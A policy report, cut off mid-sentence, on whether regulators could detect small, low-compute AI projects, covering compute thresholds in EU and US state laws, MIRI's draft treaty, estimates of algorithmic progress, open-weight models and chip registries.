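# Detecting and Stopping Small, Early-Stage AI Projects

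## What is a small AI project, and which rules reach it?

Governments that oversee artificial intelligence (AI) mostly watch its largest developers. American and European lawmakers have placed the heaviest duties on developers of models that take enormous computing power to train, and researchers who study how to verify international AI agreements mostly focus on finding data centres with thousands of specialised chips. A small project starts with a few people and a few chips, so it falls outside both categories. Its first months of work look like those of a university laboratory or a young software firm, and most such projects are one or the other.

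A low-resource actor is a person, group, firm or small state that works with far less computing power, money and staff than a leading AI company. Its project is early-stage until it has trained or acquired a system whose capabilities would themselves cause concern. Almost all such projects are harmless and stay so. The worry is about the rare exception, and whether an oversight body could notice it in time and do anything about it. That body could be a regulator, an export-control office, a police force, an intelligence service or, one day, a treaty organisation.

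### Compute, algorithms and data

An AI model is essentially a very long list of numbers, called parameters or weights. Training adjusts those numbers until the model does its tasks well. Developers begin with pre-training, in which the model learns general patterns from a huge body of text, code or images. Next comes post-training, which changes what an existing model can or will do and usually takes far less computing power.

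An AI project needs compute (the computing power used to train or run a system), algorithms (the methods) and data (what the model learns from). Compute is the easiest for an authority to count because chips are expensive physical objects with a short supply chain, whereas methods spread through papers and people's knowledge, and data moves as files. Nvidia designs most AI chips and the Taiwanese firm TSMC makes them, on machines that only the Dutch firm ASML builds, according to MIRI's *Summary*. This is a digest of a draft treaty by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit that wants a halt to the most advanced AI work. However, better algorithms keep reducing the compute needed for a given capability, so any fixed limit on compute allows more capable systems over time.

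The unit of compute is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. FLOP measure the total compute used in a training run, and FLOP per second measure a chip's speed. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, by Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues, compares the total to the distance a car has travelled. The totals are so large that people write them as powers of ten, so adding one to the exponent means ten times as much compute.

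An AI chip is a processor built for AI work in data centres, unlike the graphics card in a gaming PC. The standard reference is Nvidia's H100, which performs about 10^15 FLOP per second. MIRI estimates that this is three to ten times the capacity of most consumer hardware. Researchers measure clusters in H100-equivalents so that a limit still refers to the same amount of computing power when faster chips arrive.

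Some developers publish their models' weights. Anyone can then download, run and post-train these open-weight models, and nobody can recall them. Small projects can therefore start from a model that they could never have paid to train. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) estimated in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, the full text of MIRI's draft treaty, that between 50 and 100 models had taken more than 10^24 FLOP to train by the middle of 2025. They conceded that no authority could stop people from using the many models in this group whose weights were already public.

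### Who runs small projects

Independent researchers are the smallest actors. They work alone or in small groups and pay for chips themselves or from a grant. Small firms have more money and leave more records, since they have investors, payrolls and tax returns, and a regulator can often find out what they are doing by asking them. Ideological groups and criminal organisations are presumably much rarer and more worrying. Fines won't deter a group that wants mass harm, or that believes a superhuman AI ought to exist whatever the law, though the group may lack the skill to succeed. A criminal organisation has cash and some practice in buying things discreetly, and probably wants a tool for fraud or extortion more than it wants to advance research. A small state counts as a small actor because it has little compute, but unlike a start-up, it controls its own territory and can keep foreign inspectors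 out.

Researchers designed most verification schemes with large state programmes in mind. Scher and colleagues give two examples of threats to their agreement, which are countries that stay outside it and covert state-backed projects in countries that have joined. They call verification practical because frontier development takes thousands of expensive, specialised chips, and they expect intelligence agencies to know already where the large data centres are. Neither point applies to a project with sixteen chips, which needs no special building or new power line. But unless a government sponsors the project, its people are subject to the local police and courts and cannot classify their paperwork.

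Few small AI projects are hidden in the strict sense that their operators conceal them from an authority entitled to know about them. Where the law places no requirements on small developers, no authority is entitled to know about their projects, which are merely unobserved.

### From chips to training compute

A simple product gives the training compute that a cluster can deliver:

training compute = number of chips × FLOP per second per chip × utilisation × seconds

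Utilisation is the share of a chip's rated speed that a real training run gets out of it. The rest goes on waiting for data and for other chips, and 40% is a reasonable assumption for a well-run cluster. A year has about 3.15 × 10^7 seconds. Sixteen H100s therefore perform 16 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 3.15 × 10^7 operations in a year, or about 2 × 10^23 FLOP. A thousand H100s perform about 1.3 × 10^25. The same arithmetic gives the time that each cluster needs for a given total:

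| Training compute | 16 H100s | 1,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| 10^22 FLOP | 18 days | 7 hours |
| 10^23 FLOP | 6 months | 3 days |
| 10^24 FLOP | 5 years | 4 weeks |
| 10^25 FLOP | 50 years | 9½ months |
| 10^26 FLOP | 500 years | 8 years |

Scher and colleagues put the price of sixteen H100s at about $500,000 in 2025, so a thousand would have cost about $30 million before buildings, power and networking. They estimate that sixteen chips would take around a week to perform 10^22 FLOP, while the table gives eighteen days. The estimates differ because they assume different effective chip speeds. A week is right if the chips run at their full rated speed in a 16-bit number format, or at about half their rated speed in the faster 8-bit format. An oversight body should treat any such figure as accurate to within a factor of two or three.

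DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open-weight model that Scher and colleagues place near the state of the art as of August 2025, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train. A thousand H100s could repeat that run in three months, while sixteen would need fifteen years. With 2025 methods, a sixteen-chip project therefore could not pre-train a strong general model from scratch, but it could post-train one that somebody else had released.

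### The lines that legislators drew

A compute threshold is an amount of compute above which a rule applies. Lawmakers would rather regulate what a model can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training. Developers can estimate compute in advance, and others can check it afterwards.

Pistillo and colleagues trace the first working compute threshold to President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023. It required companies to report to the federal government on models trained with more than 10^26 operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, the threshold was 10^23, the only figure in the order that a small cluster could reach. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

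In the European Union, regulators presume under Article 51 of the AI Act that a general-purpose model carries systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The developer must then evaluate the model, mitigate those risks, report serious incidents and secure the weights. MIRI cites an estimate that about 30 models were above that threshold as of 2025. A thousand H100s would reach it within a year. Below the threshold, providers of general-purpose models must still prepare technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data, with some exemptions for open models. Guidelines that the European Commission issued in July 2025 use 10^23 FLOP as a rough sign that a model is general-purpose. These documentation duties do little to help regulators find developers who don't come forward.

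California's governor vetoed a strict bill, SB 1047, in 2024 and signed a milder one, SB 53, in September 2025. SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI with a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). New York and Illinois followed the same template. It defines a "frontier model" as a broadly capable model that took more than 10^26 operations to train, and a "large frontier developer" as a developer of such models with annual revenue above $500 million, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* reports that the governor of Illinois signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026 and that it takes effect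 on 1 January 2027, with the duty to publish a safety framework starting a year later.

The revenue test splits the duties into two tiers. Under the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, every frontier developer must publish a short transparency report with each new model, report critical safety incidents within 72 hours and refrain from misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Only large developers must also publish a safety framework and send the state regular summaries of their risk assessments. The clause on civil penalties, up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, names only large developers. The Illinois bill also has a lighter tier, so the law firm Akerman was wrong to describe everyone outside perhaps a dozen companies as exempt from it, though that description is about right for whom the state is likely to pursue.

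These three laws require nothing below 10^26 operations. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, as engrossed, encourages frontier developers to report incidents with their smaller models too, but does not require it. The clause applies only to firms that already have a frontier model. Illinois legislators took it from California's law, and New York's act has no such clause. New York exempts academic research at accredited universities, whatever its scale.

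Post-training leaves another gap. The New York and Illinois definitions count later fine-tuning towards a model's total compute. But in New York, a person is a frontier developer only if they themselves use, or intend to use, that much compute. On a plain reading, a small group that post-trains somebody else's frontier model has no obligations under the New York law. California's vetoed SB 1047 set a separate threshold for this case, at 3 × 10^25 operations and $10 million, according to Pistillo and colleagues. That threshold would also have excluded any small group.

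Congress has not changed which projects the rules reach. The FRONTIER Act, a July 2026 House bill, would cover only developers above the same 10^26 threshold, and its sponsors were still rewriting it in late November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). A Utah bill with the same two tests failed in the state senate earlier in the year, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

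### MIRI's draft treaty

Scher and colleagues start from far lower thresholds because their goal is more drastic. They propose an agreement to prevent artificial superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than people at every cognitive task, until developers know how to build it safely. The United States and China would lead the agreement through an Executive Council in which each holds a veto, and other states would join over time. A Coalition Technical Body would run inspections and propose rule changes.

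The parties would ban any training run above 10^24 FLOP. Before a run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, a developer would have to submit a report with the code, the data and an estimate of the compute, then get written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Post-training of existing models would have a separate ceiling of 10^23 FLOP. Runs below 10^22 FLOP would not need permission. Scher and colleagues chose that threshold because hobbyists would not cross it by accident and because models of that size had so far seemed harmless. They call their numbers best guesses. In an emergency, the head of the technical body could change the numbers immediately, and the change could last thirty days before the council had to agree to it.

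Under a separate hardware limit, any cluster above sixteen H100-equivalents would have to be housed in a declared and monitored facility, and states would have 120 days to find and consolidate existing ones. MIRI compares sixteen H100s to the cluster of a well-funded university laboratory. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, an earlier version on the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, notes that sixteen is twice the number the book gives as clearly safe. The remaining articles monitor the chip supply chain, restrict research into more efficient training, protect whistleblowers, allow inspections at short notice, and provide for enforcement, with measures up to sanctions and, as a last resort, force.

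Scher and colleagues argue that a cap on unmonitored clusters would make an illegally large training run infeasibly slow. This holds for a run of 10^24 FLOP, which would take sixteen chips five years. It does not hold for the two lower training limits, which the same chips would reach in eighteen days and six months. To enforce those limits, the parties would have to rely on the legal prohibition, records of chip sales and people who reveal illegal runs.

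Other proposals for an international cap go as high as 10^27 FLOP, a level no small project would reach. The table compares the main thresholds as of the end of November 2026.

| Rule | Compute line | Status | Duties below the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP | In force | Documentation, copyright policy and data summary for general-purpose models |
| California SB 53 | 10^26, with more duties above $500 million revenue | In force since January 2026 | None; voluntary incident reports by frontier developers |
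| New York RAISE Act | Same as California | Takes effect January 2027 | None |
| Illinois SB 315 | Same as California | Takes effect January 2027, framework duty from 2028 | None; voluntary incident reports by frontier developers |
| US Executive Order 14110 | 10^26; 10^23 for biological data | Revoked January 2025 | None while in force |
| FRONTIER Act (US House) | 10^26 | Pending | None |
| Draft treaty by Scher and colleagues | 10^22 monitored; 10^23 ceiling on post-training; 10^24 ban | Proposal only | None on training; clusters above 16 H100-equivalents need declaring |

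MIRI's proposed threshold for monitoring AI projects is one ten-thousandth of the threshold American states use.

### Why small developers are exempt

Legislators deliberately set compute thresholds high. Pistillo and colleagues list as one advantage of a compute threshold that regulators can single out potentially dangerous models without burdening small companies, universities and individual researchers. They want the threshold to trigger a closer look, since compute is only a rough guide to how harmful a model may be.

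Part of the reason is the cost of writing the framework and filing the reports, which is a heavier burden for a firm of five people than for a firm of five thousand. Keith's (2026) *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* reports that Matt Schruers, who heads a technology trade association, told a panel in December 2026 that inconsistent state rules weigh especially on smaller businesses and may drive some services out of a state. Schruers speaks for an industry that wants a single national standard, so his claim should be discounted somewhat, but the point about fixed costs is hard to dispute. New York's legislators moved in the same direction when they replaced a compute-based definition of a large developer with California's revenue test, which narrowed the group with the heavier duties, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

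High thresholds also keep the regulator's work manageable. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* reports that a handful of models exceed 10^26 today and cites projections of about 30 by 2027 and over 200 by 2030. A small office can keep up with that. A threshold of 10^22 would cover many university groups and start-ups, nearly all of them harmless.

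*California SB 53* (2025) exempts small developers, but its findings, in the Emerging Technology Observatory's copy, warn that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may come to pose significant catastrophic risk, and that new legislation may then be needed. A separate bill in the Illinois General Assembly repeats the passage. The exemption therefore depends on small developers staying less dangerous long enough for lawmakers to see the change coming and revisit the subject.

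That bet looks weakest for the rare project that ought to be stopped. Such a project is easiest to stop at the very beginning, when there is no dangerous model to copy or leak and a refused chip sale or even a conversation might be enough. But at that stage it looks the same as a harmless project, with some hardware, a downloaded model and a few enthusiastic people. The two differ in what the people intend, or in what they will discover by accident a year later, and counting chips won't show either. An authority that intervenes this early will mostly act against people who have done nothing wrong. If it waits for clear evidence, it loses the easy options, and if a project never crosses a compute threshold, that evidence may not appear until the system exists.

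## How much can a project achieve with little compute?

If sixteen H100s remained too few to pre-train a strong general model, an oversight body could mostly ignore small projects and monitor large data centres. That limit probably won't last, because the compute needed for a given capability keeps falling. Projects can also avoid most of that compute by starting from an open-weight model. However, who builds the strongest systems still depends largely on scale, and methods that look promising on a few chips often work less well on larger clusters.

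In a Cambridge dissertation, *Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation*, Kembery (2024) set out the worried view fairly fully, arguing that existing rules assume a "Big Compute" picture, in which powerful models come only from huge, expensive and visible clusters. Kembery named five developments that undermine this picture: small models that take little compute to train and run, hidden models that nobody reports or registers, augmented models that are improved after the original training, decentralised processes that spread the work across many places, and open-weight models. The dissertation cites a think-tank projection that the cost of training to any given level of capability falls about a thousandfold in five years. On that trend, matching the best models of 2024 would cost as much as a family car in 2029. Kembery added that progress might hit a ceiling, and that nobody knew whether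 better frontier models would make small ones easier to build or just less profitable.

### What it took to invent today's methods

A small project could discover better methods itself or use ones that others publish. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, measured how much compute such discoveries have taken. He listed 36 pretraining innovations used in Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, two open-weight models whose developers had described their training in detail, or in the three earlier models they built on. The innovations range from the transformer, the 2017 design behind nearly all language models, to techniques for splitting a training run across many chips.

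For each innovation, Barnett estimated the total compute used to train all the models for the original paper, including comparison runs. He also recorded the combined speed of the chips. Some authors sent him figures, and he left other figures blank.

Many of the compute totals are tiny. The experiments in the transformer paper took about 4 × 10^19 FLOP on a single machine with eight then-current chips. Sixteen H100s could do the same computation in under two hours. Academics developed FlashAttention, which makes a transformer's central step much faster, using about 6 × 10^20 FLOP, or a little over a day on sixteen H100s. Nine of the 36 innovations took a negligible number of operations, mostly because they were faster ways to do the same mathematics and could be checked without a full training run. Several of those nine still needed a lot of hardware at once. ZeRO, which divides a model's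 memory load among chips, used the equivalent of about fifty H100s.

Barnett found that a cap of eight H100s would have blocked only about half of the innovations, as would a cap on total operations of roughly 10^21 FLOP, the compute OpenAI used to train its 2019 model GPT-2. He concluded that caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically. A sixteen-chip project could also do far more than the second cap allows, since sixteen H100s perform 10^21 operations in under two days. Judged by total operations alone, a year on such a cluster would be enough to repeat the published experiments behind any of the 36 innovations except multi-token prediction.

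However, the finding that half of the innovations would have survived overstates what small projects can achieve now, because the catalogue goes back to 2014 and the older innovations took less compute. None of the eight innovations from 2024 would have fitted under the GPT-2 cap, and seven took more than 6 × 10^22 FLOP. All eight lack a hardware figure, so the eight-chip result comes entirely from earlier innovations. Among innovations that took significant compute, Barnett found that total compute grew by about 2.5 times a year and hardware by about 2.1 times. If those rates continued to 2028, the median innovation would take 10^24 FLOP and around a thousand H100s.

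The totals also leave out failed experiments, earlier work that each paper built on, later tests at larger scale and unpublished work at closed companies, so they understate how much compute researchers used. They may still overstate how much was needed, since few of these researchers were trying to save compute, and a strict cap would push everyone towards experiments that use less. Barnett works at MIRI, which wants legal limits on research as well as on chips, and his conclusion supports that position, though anyone can check his count because his table is public.

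### Methods that pay off only at scale

A count of innovations gives a minor tweak the same weight as the transformer. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson et al., 2025) instead measures how much compute each innovation saves. Suppose an old method reaches some level of performance with compute C, and a new method reaches the same level with C / f(C). Then f(C) is the new method's compute-equivalent gain. Earlier researchers had mostly used a single number for each innovation. Gundlach and colleagues let the gain vary with C, which made a large difference to their results.

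Researchers removed components from a small modern transformer one at a time and measured how much more compute it needed to reach the same score. Most components cut the compute needed by less than a factor of two. Together, the improvements they tested cut it by a factor of 7.9 compared with an LSTM, the type of language model that transformers replaced. Multiplying the individual savings would have predicted a factor of 21.7.

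Next they trained LSTMs and transformers at a range of sizes, up to 29 million parameters. The transformer's advantage grew as the models got better, from 7.9 times at an easy target to 29 times at a harder one. If this trend holds up to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, which they take as the scale of notable models in 2023, the advantage reaches 352 times. A second change, a better balance between model size and training data, contributes another factor of 3.7. Together, the two changes account for 88% of the progress in their reconstruction, measured on a logarithmic scale because gains multiply. At 10^16 FLOP, a decade of better algorithms may have produced only a 20-fold gain, less than the 32-fold gain they credit to better hardware. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that algorithmic progress has helped large developers more than small ones.

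This result is less reassuring for an oversight body than it looks, because "small" here means far less compute than a small project can have. Sixteen H100s perform 10^16 operations in about two seconds. They reach 1.3 × 10^22 in three and a half weeks, so a group with half a million dollars of chips can work at the large end of the range and would get nearly all of the gains up to 2023. The result matters more for future methods, if their advantages appear only at 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP. It also relies on a long extrapolation from very small models, and it leaves out better data, post-training and everything since 2023.

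Small experiments are also an unreliable guide to how ideas will perform at scale. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, cites the Google engineers Jeff Dean and Noam Shazeer as observing that many ideas do well in small experiments but scale poorly. Conversely, Gundlach and colleagues point out that a method that looks mediocre on a few chips may be a breakthrough on thousands. The transformer took little compute to invent and was by far the largest gain in their accounting, but most of its value appeared only in much bigger models. A small group could plausibly come up with the next such idea but would have a hard time distinguishing it from the ideas that fail.

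Scher infers that anyone who wants to test ideas properly will need more chips and so become easier to detect. That helps an oversight body detect ambitious projects, but not the first stage of research. He calls eight H100s "effectively undetectable" because he knows of no method that could reliably find every such cluster in the world.

Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* argues that if larger runs get more value from known methods, restricting research alone will probably not stop algorithmic progress. Barnett's figures suggest that restricting compute alone won't stop it either. The two findings are reasonably consistent, since a compute cap leaves people free to invent new methods but makes it harder to find out which ones work well.

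### How fast the compute requirement falls

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) gives the standard estimate. Based on more than 200 evaluations of language models from 2012 to 2023, it estimates that the compute needed for a given score halved about every eight months, or fell roughly threefold a year. The 95% confidence interval for the halving time is 5 to 14 months, which corresponds to a yearly fall of about 5 to 1.8 times. The thousandfold fall in Kembery's dissertation is close to what this estimate gives when combined with cheaper chips. If algorithms contribute a factor of three a year and cheaper chips contribute 1.3, the figure Barnett uses, the total fall over five years is about nine hundredfold.

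Steven Byrnes, a researcher who studies the safety of brain-like AI, collected similar figures in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026). Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, guessed that the improvement was about fourfold a year, and a separate study by Gundlach's group estimated about threefold, based on the prices of open models.

Other estimates are much higher. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) fitted a line through the models from 2023 to 2025 that reached each level of capability with the least training compute, and found that the compute required fell by a factor of 16 to 60 each year. Critics on the forum LessWrong, where it was posted, objected that a few inefficient models such as Grok might be driving the result. The reply was that the requirement still fell by a factor of 16 to 26 at the capability levels that didn't include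 those models. The top of the range is probably still too high, because newer developers may tune their models to the tests or train on material that contains the answers. Newer models also more often reason at length before answering, which reduces the training compute they need but uses more each time they run. Even so, it would be a mistake to dismiss the whole range.

At the other extreme, *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress*, a post from Gundlach's group, finds a gain of only about 1.6 times a year. It uses records from a public contest in which entrants try to train a small language model as fast as possible, and holds the data and model size fixed.

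These numbers differ largely because they measure different things. The lowest covers only improvements to the training method. The estimate by Ho and colleagues covers all of pretraining, and MIRI's also includes post-training and everything else that raises a benchmark score. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* estimates that the compute needed for a given capability falls severalfold each year, possibly tenfold or more, but warns that relaxing some of the statistical assumptions could change some estimates by nearly a factor of ten. It also suggests that better data may account for most of the gain. That would help small projects if the data is public, as much of it is, but would help them less if companies keep their best datasets private.

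The relevant rate for a small project is how fast it could catch up using everything available to it, including public data and post-training. Threefold a year looks low for that purpose, and sixtyfold looks high. Sixfold a year, a round number within Epoch AI's range, is a sensible middle case, though it is not a measurement.

### When sixteen chips would be enough

Suppose that some capability takes 10^25 FLOP to train today, which is the EU's threshold. Sixteen H100s can perform 2 × 10^23 FLOP in a year, so the requirement has to fall by a factor of fifty before it comes within their reach. The wait is

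years = log(compute needed today / compute available) ÷ log(yearly fall)

At a rate of threefold per year, the wait is log 50 ÷ log 3, or about 3.6 years. The table gives the wait for other rates and for two other starting points, 3 × 10^24 FLOP (DeepSeek-V3) and 10^26 FLOP (the American state laws).

| Yearly fall in compute needed | 3 × 10^24 FLOP today | 10^25 FLOP today | 10^26 FLOP today |
|---|---|---|---|
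| 1.6× (fixed data and model size) | 5.8 years | 8.3 years | 13 years |
| 3× (Ho and colleagues) | 2.5 years | 3.6 years | 5.7 years |
| 6× (middle case) | 1.5 years | 2.2 years | 3.5 years |
| 16× (MIRI, low) | 1.0 year | 1.4 years | 2.2 years |
| 60× (MIRI, high) | 8 months | 1 year | 1.5 years |

The run would take another year after that. But a project with a fixed budget would have faster chips by then. If the same money also buys 1.3 times more computing power each year, the wait at a rate of three times a year drops from 3.6 years to 2.9.

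Several assumptions in this example favour the small project. It assumes that the project knows the efficient methods, but Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) studied 809 models released between 2022 and 2025 and found that some companies can consistently build smaller models more efficiently than others, using techniques they don't share. The example also assumes a full year of uninterrupted running and no failed attempts, but in practice a team that has never trained a large model will waste some of its compute. And if future efficiency gains depend on scale as past ones did, a rate measured among large developers will overstate how fast compute requirements fall at 2 × 10^23 FLOP. The wait could easily be twice as long as the table shows.

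The example also assumes that absolute capability matters, rather than distance from the frontier. That is right for some harms. A person who wants a model's help with a pathogen needs one that is good enough for the job, and a better model elsewhere doesn't make theirs less useful. The assumption is much less clearly right for harms that involve a contest. Someone who attacks a bank's network with a model three years behind the frontier may find that the bank has already used stronger models to fix its weaknesses. Small projects are likely to stay behind the frontier, because Mertens and colleagues found that training compute explains 80–90% of the differences in performance there. Below the frontier, they found that shared progress and proprietary techniques substantially cut the compute needed to reach a fixed level of capability.

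Both opposing arguments are therefore sound, though they concern different dangers. A small project has almost no chance of overtaking the leading companies by pretraining with familiar methods, but it has a good chance of reaching their current capabilities within a few years. How much that matters depends on what defenders do in the meantime.

### Starting from somebody else's model

The table covers only projects that pre-train from scratch. Few small projects would have reason to do so, because they can download open-weight models that are already pre-trained. DeepSeek-V3, for example, is free to download and would take fifteen years to reproduce on sixteen H100s.

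Post-training can adapt such a model to a specific job with much less compute, though Barnett notes that the difference may shrink as developers spend more on reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and training strengthens whatever worked. Using post-training, a small project can improve abilities that the base model already has in some form, but it will struggle to add broad knowledge that the model never acquired.

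The important quantity is the lag between the first closed model with a given capability and the first open-weight model that matches it. If the lag is a year, everyone can download the capability after a year, whereas a project with sixteen chips would have to wait 3.6 years at the standard rate and then train for a year. The lag also depends on decisions by a small number of companies and could grow suddenly if they stopped publishing their weights. Because the releases are public, an oversight body can test each strong open-weight model as it appears and learn what any small project could start from, including projects it will never hear of.

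A project can also imitate a stronger model by training on that model's output. Kembery gives the example of Microsoft's Phi models, which were trained partly on textbook-style exercises generated by OpenAI's GPT-3.5. On benchmarks, they matched or beat models with about twice as many parameters. Benchmarks overstate the gains from this approach, since a model trained on textbook questions will do well on tests that resemble them and may do worse on other tasks. Imitation also requires access to the stronger model. If that model is closed, its provider sees every request, so a large-scale effort leaves records with a company that has its own reasons to object.

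Specialised biological models, which learn from sequences such as DNA or proteins instead of general text, can be useful in their field with far less compute than a chatbot needs. This is presumably why Executive Order 14110 set a much lower threshold for them than for other models. A model can predict or design sequences, but somebody still has to synthesise the material, test it and cope with failures. That work takes laboratory skill and supplies, so an authority can look for signs of those as well as for compute.

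### The argument that a new method could need very little

All of this assumes that future AI will be a more efficient version of present AI. In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes (2025) argues that it won't be, and defends a scenario long associated with MIRI's co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky, in which a small team builds a superintelligence as a "brain in a box in a basement".

He cites the human brain as evidence that such a thing is possible. Byrnes regards the cortex as a largely uniform learning algorithm, simple enough for a fairly small genome to specify, and points out that this one algorithm let humans invent farming, science and rockets. He believes that large language models lack the core of that algorithm and will never reach superintelligence, however much compute companies add. Once somebody finds the right algorithm, he expects human-level AI to train from scratch on something like one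 gaming graphics card. He says this is at least a thousand times less compute than the most demanding language models used in 2022. GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP to train, so a thousandth is 2 × 10^22, or five weeks on sixteen H100s. Of the rules now in force or proposed, only MIRI's draft treaty would require permission for a run that size.

Byrnes also expects very little warning. He guesses that getting from the first impressive version of the new method to superintelligence will take between 0 and 30 person-years of work, over two years at most. Before that version appears, the method would look like one more obscure line of research. He thinks tens of thousands of actors around the world could train such a system once they knew how, so knowing the location of every giant data centre would help only slightly.

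In a long reply to the essay, one commenter accepts that a new method might appear but disputes nearly everything about how. The commenter mainly argues that an inefficient version will come before an efficient one. That version would need a large cluster, and people would probably combine it with existing language models to get results sooner. The commenter expects somebody to automate big parts of AI research, using far more hardware, more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming card. Even a method with a simple core can take a long time to develop. A thirty-page guide could explain the essentials of a modern language model, yet researchers took years to work them out. The commenter also notes that Go programs took many years to pass through the range of human ability, and estimates that going from a skilled human level to a strongly superhuman one would take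 perhaps 30 to 300 times more compute.

Neither side has data on the method, since nobody has built it. The history of the field mostly supports the reply. Byrnes admits that sudden breakthroughs are rare in technologies with so much profit at stake, and that decades of work and billions of dollars have failed to uncover the brain's algorithm. His compute figure comes from his own views about what the brain computes, which he does not defend in the essay. Still, Gundlach and colleagues found that algorithmic progress comes more in rare, large jumps than in smooth steps, and that the biggest jumps took very little compute to make. This weakly supports Byrnes's scenario, enough that it isn't absurd.

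If the reply is right, authorities will see what is coming from work on large clusters and have a year or more to tighten the rules for small ones. If Byrnes is right, any compute threshold low enough to work would outlaw ordinary computing. He doubts that regulators could do much about researchers who play with toy models and publish the results, and he works on making such systems safe before anyone builds them. He thinks the new method is probably 5 to 25 years away.

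### AI systems as research staff

Small projects have also lacked skilled researchers. Scher estimates that the researchers relevant to frontier development number in the thousands or tens of thousands, and that the skills needed to advance the frontier are rare. An oversight body could know something about a group that small. He suggests that a project without any of these researchers would progress slowly or through a new kind of method, if at all.

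This constraint weakens as AI systems learn to do research. Scher reports that the leading companies are trying to automate their own engineers' work, and he expects AI to do a large share of AI research within several years, perhaps all of it. A small group could then rent or download expertise that it could never have hired. Authorities would also have fewer job advertisements to notice, and the group would have fewer employees who might report it. AI systems that do research are trivial to copy, and Scher considers them much harder to detect than human researchers, especially if the models are small enough for consumer hardware. He sees one advantage for authorities, which is that closely monitoring AI systems raises fewer legal and moral objections than monitoring people.

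Automated researchers would still need chips. On a sixteen-chip cluster, they would compete with their own experiments for hardware, and they would find it as hard as people do to tell which small-scale results will hold up. Scher notes that nobody has publicly established how badly a shortage of compute holds back research. If that shortage is the main obstacle, automated expertise would help a small project much less than it would help a company with a hundred thousand chips.

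Research done by others may have a larger effect on small projects. Kembery describes a "slipstream effect", in which frontier models improve algorithms and so reduce the compute that everybody else needs for dangerous capabilities. This depends on the improvements spreading through papers, open-weight releases, staff who change jobs, or theft. If they do spread, and frontier models make the compute needed fall sixfold each year instead of threefold, a sixteen-chip project that did no research would wait 2.2 years instead of 3.6 for a capability that takes 10^25 FLOP today.

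## Can chip tracking and export controls reach small buyers?

A project that post-trains a downloaded model may never publish a paper or hire a known researcher, but it still has to buy or rent chips. Governments already restrict exports of AI chips, mainly to keep them out of China, and American lawmakers also want to check where the chips are after delivery. Officials designed these measures for orders of thousands of chips. In some countries they also cover an order of sixteen, but not in the United States or most of Europe.

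### From design to resale

Nvidia and AMD, both American, design most of the AI chips on general sale but don't manufacture them. TSMC prints the circuits onto silicon wafers using ASML's extreme ultraviolet lithography machines. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make nearly all the high-bandwidth memory, which sits beside the processor and supplies it with data fast enough to avoid delays. A packaging plant, often one of TSMC's, joins the processor and memory into a single unit. Firms such as Supermicro and Dell build these units into servers, typically eight to a machine, and sell the servers to cloud companies, data centre operators, universities and distributors, some of which resell them.

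Up to the point where chips are packaged, an authority has to deal with only a few important companies, which own factories that nobody can move and have a great deal to lose from breaking the rules. American officials already make use of this. A rule that the Commerce Department issued in November 2026 requires factories and packaging plants to get a licence to ship certain advanced processors to any destination unless the designer has approved or authorised status, as The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains. No small group could afford to have its own AI chip made, so it has to buy from companies that keep records, or from somebody who bought from them.

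After server assembly, the number of sellers grows quickly, and each knows little about buyers beyond its own customers. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a Senate committee in December 2026 that chips had reached China through "our customers' customers' customer", according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026). This explanation serves his interests, since senators were asking about Nvidia's own checks, but it describes the trade fairly. TSMC can account for every chip it makes but doesn't know who will end up using it. Resellers could meet users in person, but there are a great many of them, and any one may have no staff who know the export rules.

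### What a chip registry would record

A registry would connect the factory's records to the final owner's. At the packaging plant, the manufacturer would put a serial number on the outside of each chip, and ideally a cryptographic key inside it, and enter the chip in a database. The server maker would record which chips went into which machine. At every sale, the seller and buyer would both report the transfer, as they do with cars in many countries, and the new owner would give an address. Owners would also report moves, repairs and thefts. The registry would close a chip's entry only after a licensed recycler confirmed that the chip had been destroyed.

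For small projects, the main benefit would come from honest buyers. An oversight body would have a list of everyone who owns sixteen chips, with their addresses. Nearly everyone on it would be harmless, so the list would be of little use unless the body compared it with other information.

The registry would do less well at noticing a few chips that had gone missing. Suppose that inspectors check a random sample of all registered chips. The chance that the sample includes at least one missing chip is about

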